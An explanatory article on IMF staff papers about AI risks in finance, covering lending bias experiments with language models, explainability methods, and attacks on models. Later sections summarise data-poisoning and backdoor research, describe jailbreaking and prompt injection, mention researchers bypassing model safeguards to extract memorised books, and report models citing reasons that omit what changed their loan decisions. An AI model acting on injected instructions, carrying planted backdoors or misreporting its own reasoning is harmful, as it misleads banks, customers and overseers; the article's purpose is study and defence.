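# The IMF on the Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Finance: The 2021 Departmental Paper and the 2023 Note on Generative AI

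## The two papers and how they sort the risks

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of governments that oversees the international monetary system, lends to member countries in difficulty and advises them on economic policy. National authorities, not the IMF, supervise banks. The IMF looks for threats to financial stability and advises those authorities on their work. On the IMF's *Digital Payments and Finance* page, its staff write that its task includes contributing to "countries' economic and financial stability".

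As banks and investment firms came to rely on artificial intelligence (AI), IMF staff wrote two papers on its risks. *Powering the Digital Economy* covers AI in finance as a whole. El Bachir Boukherouaa and Ghiath Shabsigh led the work with six collaborators, and the IMF's departments for money and capital markets and for information technology issued it in October 2021. After OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa wrote a shorter sequel without their collaborators. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, published on 22 August 2023, examines what generative AI changed.

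Neither paper is IMF policy, and no government has to act on either. The 2021 paper is a departmental paper, part of a series for staff research on questions that concern many countries. The 2023 paper is a fintech (financial technology) note, a format that offers policymakers practical advice from staff, according to the IMF's *FinTech Notes* page. Both carry the same disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the Fund, its Executive Board or its management.

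### Machine learning and generative AI

Early AI programs followed "if this, then that" rules written by experts, and they were useless in any situation the rules did not cover. Machine learning replaces the written rules with examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It collects records of past borrowers, with their income, debts and payment history (the inputs) and whether each one repaid (the output). A learning algorithm searches for a mapping from inputs to output, using a performance measure to compare candidates, and the bank applies the best one to new applicants. The bank does not need to know the form of the mapping in advance, unlike in the older practice of choosing an equation and estimating its parameters.

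Specialists call this supervised learning, because the examples include the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers. An algorithm might group card payments into clusters and flag any payment outside them as possible fraud. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives feedback from its surroundings and adjusts, as when a program learns chess. A persistent problem is overfitting, in which a model matches its training data closely but does badly on new cases. Deep learning uses many layers, each building on simpler patterns found by the previous layer. It handles hard tasks such as recognising faces well, but is very difficult to explain.

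Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images or code. The systems that produce text are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of writing to predict the next word. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa describe how these models work. The model turns each word or fragment of a word into a list of numbers and adds a marker of its position. A mechanism called self-attention then weighs how much every other word in the passage matters to each one, and a small network transforms the result. The model repeats these two steps through many layers. It then assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and builds the answer one word at a time, without checking at any step whether the sentence is true.

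### What financial firms use it for

Boukherouaa and colleagues survey uses of AI in five areas. In forecasting, they cite evidence that machine learning often beats methods based on linear regression, the standard statistical tool. In investment and banking, fund managers had gone furthest in adopting AI. Banks moved more slowly because their data are confidential, though lenders could already score an applicant with no credit history from bill payments, social media and search activity. Compliance departments use AI to reduce false alarms, which make up the vast majority of money-laundering alerts. Among supervisors, the Bank of Thailand uses AI to analyse the minutes of financial institutions' board meetings and check whether the boards follow the rules. Central banks had been slowest to adopt AI in their own work, but some were experimenting. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, for example,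 was feeding about 550 economic indicators into models that estimate current growth.

*Powering the Digital Economy* (2021) cites a survey to show how fast the industry was moving. In that survey, 77 percent of respondents expected AI to be of high or very high importance to their business within two years, and 85 percent were already using it in some form. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the World Economic Forum surveyed the 151 respondents in 2019 and published the results in *Transforming Paradigms* (2020). The most recent comparable source is the Centre's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, on which the IMF was a partner. Of 352 financial firms that answered between October 2025 and January 2026, 81 percent were piloting AI or had gone further.

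These figures do not show whether AI use rose or fell. The 77 percent figure is a forecast of AI's importance, while the 81 percent figure is a report of its use. The 85 and 81 percent figures come from different samples and questions, and firms keen on AI are the most likely to volunteer for such surveys. The kind of AI has changed more clearly. In the 2026 survey, 71 percent of firms were at least piloting generative AI, which had become more common only since 2022.

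### The risk table of 2021

A table at the back of the 2021 paper sorts the risks by source. A condensed version follows.

| Source | Risk category | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Quality and availability | Inaccurate or second-best results |
| | Privacy | Leaks that undermine public trust |
| | Embedded bias | Discrimination |
| Algorithm | Robustness of performance | Failure to recognise structural shifts in the data |
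| | Explainability | Difficulty in explaining decisions or telling whether they are appropriate |
| | Privacy | Accidental leaks through the model's own operation |
| | Embedded bias | Discrimination |
| | Governance of development | Poorly prepared systems going into live use |
| Cybersecurity | Traditional threats | Human or software failures |
| | Data poisoning | Corrupted training |
| | Input manipulation | A system misled while in operation |
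| | Model extraction or inversion | Theft of the training data or of the model |
| Technology management | Operational capacity | Poor deployment, operation and risk management |
| | Outsourcing | Exposure to the failures of outside suppliers |
| Systemic | Network effects | A few AI providers on which the whole system depends |
| | Risk assessment | Firms judging risks and borrowers alike, so that danger builds up |
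| | Interconnectedness | One wrong assessment spreading quickly |
| | Regulatory gaps | Technology outpacing the rules, and providers outside their reach |

Bias and privacy each appear twice because the risks are sorted by origin. Lending records can reflect past prejudice before anyone builds a model from them, and developers can add their own when they choose the model's features. A bank can lose the customer data it stores, and a finished model can reveal details of the people whose records went into it. The origin of a risk matters to a supervisor because cleaning the data does not fix a badly designed model.

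The paper supports some rows of the table with much more argument than others. Its chapter on risks has sections on bias, explainability, cybersecurity, privacy, robustness and financial stability, but none on technology management. A bank that buys a system its own staff cannot run or check has a serious problem, yet the paper covers this in little more than two rows of the table and some general remarks about skills and suppliers. It also does not estimate the probability or size of any of the eighteen entries, or separate harms that had already happened from those that were only anticipated. A supervisor could use the table as a checklist, but not to decide which bank to inspect first.

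### The regrouping of 2023

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa keep most of these risks but regroup them under four headings: risks inherent in the technology (privacy and embedded bias), performance risks (robustness, synthetic data and explainability), cybersecurity, and financial stability. They drop the division between data and algorithm, with some reason. A bank that builds a credit model can choose and inspect its training records, but a bank that rents a language model gets the data and the algorithm together from someone else.

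The 2023 note drops technology management as a category, although a footnote on dependence on a few AI providers returns to the concern about outside suppliers. The note also leaves out the governance of how firms develop and run these systems, saying that the issues are much the same as in 2021.

The 2023 note makes two main additions to the 2021 list of risks. The first is hallucination, in which a model produces a false but plausible answer. The note places it under robustness. A language model's error can be an invented fact in a fluent report, rather than the wrong score a credit model might give. The second is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical pattern of real ones, which had no entry in the 2021 table. The note also separates public chatbots from enterprise systems, which a firm runs for its own use. According to the note, firms are likely to manage the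 risks better with enterprise systems, but these may cost too much for smaller institutions.

### What the authors advise

In their 2021 paper, Boukherouaa and colleagues advise regulators to "broadly welcome" AI in finance while preparing for its risks by hiring experts, building up knowledge, updating laws, talking to the industry and educating consumers. They present this advice as consistent with the IMF and World Bank's *The Bali Fintech Agenda* (2018), a framework of twelve elements for national policy on financial technology that also guides the two institutions' staff in their work on the subject. They list the benefits and dangers of AI at length but never weigh them against each other in numbers.

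The authors also make two recommendations that go beyond financial supervision. They want countries to include these preparations in national AI strategies, which about 60 countries had by then, and to cooperate internationally so that poorer countries do not fall further behind. They worry that AI has mostly benefited advanced economies and a few emerging markets, although cheaper assessment of borrowers could help most where no credit registry exists. They call for investment in infrastructure, a supportive business environment, skills and risk management, and say international organisations could help by sharing knowledge and raising money.

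The paper argues well for helping poorer countries, but its case for national AI strategies is weaker. It says AI in finance "has proven to be most effective" where such strategies exist, yet its annex on the subject only describes the strategies and draws general lessons from them. The annex does not compare results between countries with and without a strategy.

The 2023 note is more cautious than the 2021 paper. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa still see great promise in generative AI but want firms to approach it "with caution". Because they expect regulation to take time, they want supervisors in the interim to build up their capacity, watch closely how firms apply the technology, and work with industry and with their counterparts abroad. They also want financial firms to keep generative AI under close human supervision, in proportion to the harm it could do. A tool that drafts an analysis for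 a person to read needs less supervision than a system that makes and executes decisions. The principle is sensible, but Shabsigh and Boukherouaa do not explain how to measure the risk or how much supervision is enough. These questions have become more pressing as firms try out agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions on their own. In the 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 percent of firms were at least piloting it.

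### How good the evidence is

Both papers review other people's work, so the strength of their claims depends on their sources, which vary in quality. The 2021 paper draws on peer-reviewed computer science and central bank research. It also cites the consultancy McKinsey for an estimate that AI is worth $1 trillion to banking, and a TED talk for the statement that biased data produce biased models. The 2023 paper had less to draw on because ChatGPT was nine months old. It relies on a security firm's blog for attacks on chatbots and on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog for the merits of synthetic data. It cites a 2020 paper as an example of research into explaining generative AI, but that paper's title refers to deep learning on structured data, which means tables of records, not generated text.

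One claim about benefits shows how a finding can come to sound more certain as others repeat it. According to the 2021 paper, research finds that machine learning "reduces banks' losses on delinquent customers by up to 25 percent". The source is Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010), *Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms*. (The 2021 paper cites it as "Khandani, Adlar, and Lo", mistaking Adlar Kim's first name for a surname.) The three researchers combined account transactions with credit bureau files for a sample of one large American bank's customers, covering January 2005 to April 2009, to forecast which credit-card holders would fall at least 90 days behind on payments. The forecasts were good: for the first three months of 2009, when 2.57 percent of accounts fell that far behind, the model correctly flagged 2.13 percent of all accounts and wrongly flagged another 1.06 percent.

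The savings, however, are hypothetical. Khandani and colleagues suppose that the bank cuts the unused credit of every flagged customer to zero, and they compare the result with a lender that takes no action at all. In one of their calculations a customer who is heading for default runs up the balance by 30 percent first, so a timely cut saves 0.3 of the original balance out of an eventual loss of 1.3. Cutting off a good customer costs the bank about 0.14 of the balance in lost interest, at 5 percent a year over three years. Applied to the accounts of early 2009, these assumptions give

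(2.13 × 0.3 − 1.06 × 0.14) ÷ (2.57 × 1.3) ≈ 0.15,

or a saving of about 15 percent of losses. Even perfect foresight would save only 0.3 ÷ 1.3, about 23 percent.

Khandani and colleagues give their overall range as 6 to 25 percent in the abstract and 6 to 23 percent in the conclusion, where they call the estimates crude. The IMF authors used the top of the wider range, 25 percent, and presented the estimate as a finding. They also left out the baseline, which matters because a bank that already manages credit lines with ordinary credit scores would gain less than one that does nothing.

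The 2023 note has a different weakness, an appendix table that compares eleven language models by maker, size, release date and test score. The note cites no source for the table, and its reference list includes no paper on any of the eleven models. Some entries also look doubtful. The table lists models from four different makers as having exactly 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it lists both GPT-3 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's models, at 175 billion. It dates GPT-3's release to November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, which suggests that someone confused the model with the chatbot.

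Any figure from that table needs checking against another source, but the risk arguments do not rely on the table. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa refer to it once, in their introduction, to show that competitors had followed ChatGPT. Their later reasoning about opaque models requires only that the models be very large, and their arguments about bias, privacy, attacks and financial stability do not depend on who made a model or when.

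## Biased and unexplained decisions

Boukherouaa and colleagues begin their chapter on risks with embedded bias, which they define as a computer system's systematic and unfair discrimination against some people in favour of others. A model that makes random mistakes is inaccurate but not biased in this sense, because its mistakes are not systematic. A lender that charges more for riskier loans treats people differently, but not necessarily unfairly.

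### How bias enters a credit model

Bias can start with a shortage of data. Groups with more records in the training data tend to do better, because the model's predictions about them are less uncertain. An invented example shows how this can happen without any prejudice. Suppose that two groups both repay their loans 90 percent of the time, and that a lender has 10,000 records from one group and 100 from the other. The lender is careful, so it approves a group only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its repayment rate exceeds 85 percent. That lower end is roughly

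0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ n),

where n is the number of records. It comes to 89.4 percent for the larger group and 84.1 percent for the smaller one, so the lender refuses the smaller group although both repay equally well. About 140 records would have been enough, but a lender that refuses everyone in a group never collects them. The harm also depends on the lender's caution. If it had looked only at the average, it would have treated the two groups alike.

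More records do not help when the records reflect prejudice. The 2021 paper's example is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring decisions, which had favoured men. The tool marked down any CV that contained the word "women". A credit model trained on loan officers' past approvals could become biased in the same way. A model trained on repayments avoids some of this bias, but it has no repayment records for applicants the officers rejected.

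Designers can also introduce bias when they choose a model's features and when they judge its outputs during training. The paper gives no example from finance, but an obvious one is an applicant's address, which can stand in for race.

Boukherouaa and colleagues also report the opposite view, that models can reduce bias. A model interprets the same facts the same way for every applicant, which a loan officer might not, and an auditor can test a model more thoroughly than they can test a person. American mortgage lenders have long used automated underwriting, so their loans allow a partial check of this view. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, forthcoming in an American Economic Association journal, compares minority borrowers with otherwise identical White borrowers. It finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller gaps in access to loans but slightly larger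 gaps in their cost.

Race-blind systems can still produce unequal results. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's website, reports that government automated systems approve minority applicants less often even though they are not given applicants' race. These applicants tend to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the property's value. Such risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, at least some of which is due to factors the researchers could not observe directly. Statistics cannot settle whether the explained part is unfair, because that depends on how one judges the history behind the credit scores.

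### What generative AI adds

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa write that selecting training data to reduce bias is far harder with a language model, because the data cover much of the web and reflect the prejudices of the people who wrote it. The user's prompt can add further bias. For example, a loan officer who asks why an applicant is risky may get a harsher answer than one who asks for a neutral assessment.

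The 2023 note also predicts that website owners will start writing pages to influence the training of language models, much as they now write them to rank higher in search results. The resulting bias could be hard to detect. The note gives no example of this affecting a financial firm.

The 2023 note warns that a bank that relies too heavily on generated customer profiles could misjudge or discriminate against its clients, and that a chatbot could misdirect some groups of customers, who may not know they are talking to a machine. The bank's legal duties stay the same either way. The note reports no tests of language models on lending decisions, but researchers have since run several.

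### Experiments with loan applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, varying only the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points. The gap was wider for applicants with weak credit.

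The researchers ran the test in April 2024 on eight models from three companies. All eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants, although Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. The higher rates did not seem to reflect risk, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of actual loans fell behind on payments about equally often.

A lender would be unlikely to tell a model the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tried indirect signals. When they replaced the racial label with a typically Black or white name, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the rate gap to 0.10 points. Moving the applicant from the city with the state's smallest share of Black residents to the city with the largest raised the rate by 0.06 points and had no significant effect on approvals.

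Newer models may be less biased by names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, consumer credit files and emergency patients. They put 40 names on each of twelve profiles per field and asked the models to rate, accept or rank the resulting candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In rankings, the order in which they listed the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference, or more. The study does not rule out bias in lending, however, because the credit rankings were too imprecise to exclude a gap as large as the one an earlier study reported, and names are a weak signal of race.

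Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps between neighbourhoods in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They copied each application, keeping the finances identical but changing the location to a mostly White area of the same city region with a similar income level. Three of the four models they tested refused the originals significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7 percent of the originals and 34.0 percent of the copies.

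The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among applications from Hispanic areas of New York that it refused in both versions, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the copies. Applicants can respond to a specific reason by reducing a debt or disputing an income figure, but "Other" gives them nothing to act on. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history.

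Telling a model to be fair had mixed results. When Bowen and colleagues added the words "You should use no bias in making this decision", GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues told Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood, which cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points. When they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap grew to 14.1 points.

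Agarwal and colleagues used small models that a bank would be less likely to choose, and they had no credit scores to include, so the neighbourhood may have counted for more than it would in practice. They also used a prompt format the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the fairness instructions. The three experiments differ too much in models, tasks and signals of race to show a trend. A bank cannot assume from the 2024 results that a current model discriminates. It also cannot assume that addresses are harmless because a test with names found no bias, so it has to test the model it uses with its own prompts and the information its applications contain.

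### Explaining a decision

An applicant who is refused needs to know the true reason, and the bank needs to know it to defend the decision. Boukherouaa and colleagues give three reasons why machine learning models can be hard to understand: a model may be too complicated to interpret, its users may not know which signals it responds to, and it may combine the outputs of several other models. They add that explaining a model also carries a risk, because outsiders who understand it can manipulate it.

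The 2021 paper also describes, but does not measure, a general trade-off between explainability and flexibility, meaning a model's capacity to fit many different patterns. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights explain the score. A model with millions of parameters can capture patterns that a linear one misses, but no single parameter means much on its own. The size of the trade-off will vary from task to task, and a bank can check it by fitting both kinds of model to the same records. If the simple model predicts almost as well, the bank has little reason to use the opaque one.

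The paper lists five ways to explain a model. A bank can choose a model that is simple by design, such as a linear model or a decision tree. During development, it can vary the inputs and see how the output responds. For a model already in use, it can estimate how much each input contributed to a single decision. It can also fit a simple model that imitates the complex one, though the imitation may not be faithful. Finally, researchers are developing separate models that learn to explain a system from its responses to many small changes in the input.

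For single decisions, one method the authors mention is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It is a feature's average contribution to the score over every order in which one could add the features. In symbols, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when the model knows only the features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

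A hypothetical loan model uses two features, the applicant's income and debt. It gives a score of 0.50 with neither feature, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone, and 0.45 with both.

| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
| Debt first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.125 | −0.175 |

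The two averages add up to −0.05, the difference between the final and starting scores. The bank can tell the applicant that debt lowered the score by more than income raised it.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for a model with 20 features requires considering more than a million sets of features, so analysts usually estimate the values from a sample. Most models also need every input, so analysts have to choose a substitute value for any feature left out of a set, and that choice affects the results. Shapley values describe how the model behaves, but they cannot show that it is right about the borrower.

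The method is hard to apply to generated text. A credit model has a fixed list of inputs and one score to divide among them. A language model may read thousands of words whose meanings depend on each other, and deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence instead of removing a feature from it. An analyst can still calculate what made one word, such as "approve", more likely, but a three-page risk report has no single number to divide. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa add that tracing an answer back to the training data is exceedingly difficult, especially when the model has made the answer up.

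### Written reasons and internal signals

Language models can write out reasons for their decisions, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that these reasons can leave out what changed the decision. They gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications and altered one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said they belonged to a minority religion. Where this changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

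Interpretability researchers look for explanations inside the model instead. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined Google's Gemma 3. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper gives their own views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved nearly equal shares of the two groups, 27.1 and 27.3 percent, but the average difference between its internal representations of them grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

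To test whether that difference could affect decisions, the researchers magnified it and added it to the model's middle layers while the model processed applications with White names. Almost all the approvals became refusals. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect. The researchers then tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can understand, but found none that corresponded to race. The tool may have been too small, or the model may have spread the information over many features.

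Tripathy and Buckmann had to amplify the racial signal to change Gemma 3's decisions, so these results do not show that the model uses race when it judges an ordinary application. In Qwen2.5, another model they tested, decisions flipped most easily for applications with Black names. They do show that a model with equal approval rates can still contain a racial signal that could affect decisions under other conditions. They could detect this signal and measure its influence, but they could not tell a bank which part of the model to repair.

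### Texts, decisions and agents

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa proposed a way to use models that no one can fully explain. "GenAI output does not consist of decisions but of texts", they wrote in 2023, so it should be used for advice and analysis. People should make the decisions and take responsibility for them, and the firm should understand how the model produces its output and what its limits are.

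The weakness of the argument is that text becomes a decision as soon as another program acts on it. Bowen and colleagues asked their models to reply with two numbers, one for approval and one for the interest rate. If a bank feeds a reply of "0,7.5" straight into its lending software, the software refuses the applicant. The 2023 note partly acknowledges this by calling for closer supervision of systems that make and execute decisions.

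By 2026 such systems were being used for payments. The IMF staff note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe 2026) describes a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". A customer might tell an AI agent to buy the latest book on a subject at the best price, and let it choose where and when to buy. Adoption is at an early stage, and people usually still confirm the purchase. But Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature already completes purchases on other companies' websites for Amazon customers.

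Davidovic and Tourpe would allow AI in these decisions but propose separating its reasoning from the payment. The agent interprets the customer's wishes and proposes a transaction. Fixed rules then check the proposal against a digitally signed mandate, which sets out what the agent may do and how much it may spend. If the proposal passes, an ordinary payment system carries it out without reinterpreting it.

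When a person sets payment limits for an AI agent in advance, that person is responsible for the limits but not for each payment. This fits awkwardly with the law in most countries, which requires a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. The rules can also confirm that a payment is within its limit, but not that the AI agent chose well. In lending, a similar check could stop an AI agent from granting too large a loan, but it would not catch an unfair refusal, because a refusal produces no payment to check.

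### Bias plans and rules on explanation

The 2021 paper's main remedy for bias is that firms making significant use of AI, particularly in lending and risk management, should produce a plan that discloses their data sources, identifies what in the data could cause bias, and explains how they will monitor the results and comply with anti-discrimination law. Boukherouaa and colleagues would make the plan part of operational risk management, the work a bank does to prevent losses from failed processes, people and systems. This would make someone in the bank responsible for addressing bias. It also treats bias mainly as a risk to the bank, which may lose very little by rejecting creditworthy applicants.

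The later experiments suggest what such a plan should test. Agarwal and colleagues want auditors to compare the reasons for refusals as well as the approval rates. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend prompting the model in several formats and planting a known disparity to check that the test can detect one. Tripathy and Buckmann would add tests of the model's internal signals. In their view, checking outputs alone does not provide the safety that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 call for.

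The 2021 paper suggests that regulators could ask for more explanation where a model's output has more impact. For example, a mortgage refusal would need a fuller explanation than a chatbot's answer about opening hours. The paper found explainability requirements in only a few places at the time, including the European Union, Hong Kong and Singapore.

Four years later, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) took up the question in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They suggest that regulators may have to accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that firms manage the risks. They are stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, saying that regulators could allow complex AI only for certain types of risk, or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model's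 result.

A capital floor protects a bank's depositors if a model underestimates risk, but it does not help an applicant whom the model rejects. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision, and citing internal policies is not enough. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, have also begun to require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, under frameworks issued in December 2025 and April 2026. Agarwal and colleagues note that Regulation B dates from a time when lenders wrote their own explanations. They leave open whether a reason written by a model must be traceable to facts in the application, and who is accountable when the model belongs to another company.

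## Cyberattacks and the loss of private data

Boukherouaa and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI systems face the same threats as other software, plus three kinds of attack that exploit how a model learns from data and responds to it.

### Attacks on models

In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to a model's training data, and the model learns the wrong rule from them. A poisoned fraud detector might treat one type of theft as ordinary spending. In a subtler version, the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger. This hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, can go unnoticed in a bank's routine tests because they are unlikely to include the trigger. When an attacker uses the backdoor, the bank loses money and can no longer trust the tests the model passed.

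In an input attack, the attacker alters the data fed to a model already in use, without changing the model itself. For example, changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a recognition system mislabel it. A bank that uses such a system to check identity documents could open an account for an impostor. The damage is limited to the altered inputs, whereas a poisoned model stays unreliable until the bank repairs or replaces it.

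Extraction attacks also target a working model, but they are meant to steal information. The attacker tries to recover the training data or copy the model itself, sometimes with no more access than an ordinary user has. A variant called membership inference reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging. If a bank built a model from the records of customers in default, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that the person defaulted. Boukherouaa and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation were not designed for such attacks.

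They want regulators to extend cybersecurity rules to cover all three kinds of attack. Firms that supply or use AI would have to detect and report attacks, protect their training data, and keep both the model and the data confidential. They discuss these attacks without citing a case from a bank.

Language models brought a new form of input attack, the manipulated prompt. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa describe "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its developer's rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. How much private data a bank could lose depends on what the model can access. An assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their accounts could expose much more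 than one that only summarises public news.

### How hard is it to poison a model?

According to Boukherouaa and colleagues, poisoning requires "privileged access to model and training information". That claim is reasonable for a model that a bank trains on its own loan records, since an attacker would have to get into those records. It fits language models less well, because they learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish.

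In 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought this danger might not yet be material, because the models of the time used web data from before 2021, when few people had a reason to plant text for language models. They expected the situation to change quickly. But the reassurance was weak even in 2023. They warned in the same note that public chatbots continuously use what people type for further training, so the training data included newer text.

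Two years later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker could poison a language model by planting 250 documents in its training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). In a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), those documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be 260 million tokens.

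The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the malicious documents.

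Producing gibberish is much less harmful than following a hidden instruction to approve a fraudulent payment. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its account of the study, Anthropic says that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. It also says that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

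Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, sampled pages from a late-2025 web archive and simulated the filtering that developers apply. They estimated that outsiders without access to any developer's systems could get text into a training set through about 0.13 percent of pages, by adding it to other people's websites. In separate experiments, they planted text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, which is closer to the kind of bias that could distort investment advice. The bias outlasted later training but was weaker in larger models. About 40 percent of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15 percent in one with 709 million. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found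 that a more dangerous planted behaviour survived clean later training and instead grew stronger with size, in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

Neither experiment shows what would happen in the far larger models that banks rent. But the 2021 paper's claim about privileged access no longer holds for models trained on the web, and the 2023 note's reassurance about old data is now out of date.

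Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought firms' own specialised systems could be particularly vulnerable because they use smaller, more focused data sets that an attacker could target. Work by Souly and colleagues gives this some support. When they adapted existing models with extra training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even as the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would still have to reach the firm's data, perhaps through a contractor, and there has been much less research on how practical that is.

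### How private data escape

Customers can lose their privacy without any break-in. One way is re-identification, in which an analyst works out who someone is from the pattern of their behaviour. Suppose a bank removes the names from a million customers' card records. One customer in 50 uses a certain supermarket, one in 200 a certain gym and one in 500 a certain garage. If these habits are independent, the share of customers with all three is

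1 ÷ (50 × 200 × 500) = 1 in 5 million,

so a person who has all three is probably the only one in the data. Anyone who knows those three facts can then read the rest of that person's spending. Real habits overlap more, because neighbours use the same shops, but a year of card payments also contains far more than three facts. Machine learning makes it practical to search for such matches across whole data sets.

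A model can also memorise records from its training data and reproduce them later, even if the bank has deleted the originals. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation in four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8 percent of the book, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0 percent.

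This was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10 percent or less. A famous novel also appears on the web many times, in whole or in part, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!", calls the threat from word-for-word memorisation overstated, especially for text that occurs fewer than four times in the training data. Most people's bank details should therefore be safer than the text of a bestseller. This reasoning applies less to a bank that trains a model on its own files, because the same customer's name and address may recur in hundreds of documents.

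Estimates of how much of their training data models memorize vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier figures of between 0.1 and 10 percent of training sequences, each specific to the models and methods used. Some of the confusion comes from poor tests, since a model may complete a sentence correctly because it is predictable or the prompt gives the answer away. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text that the model has never seen. A bank could do this by comparing results for customer records used in training with results for records it held back.

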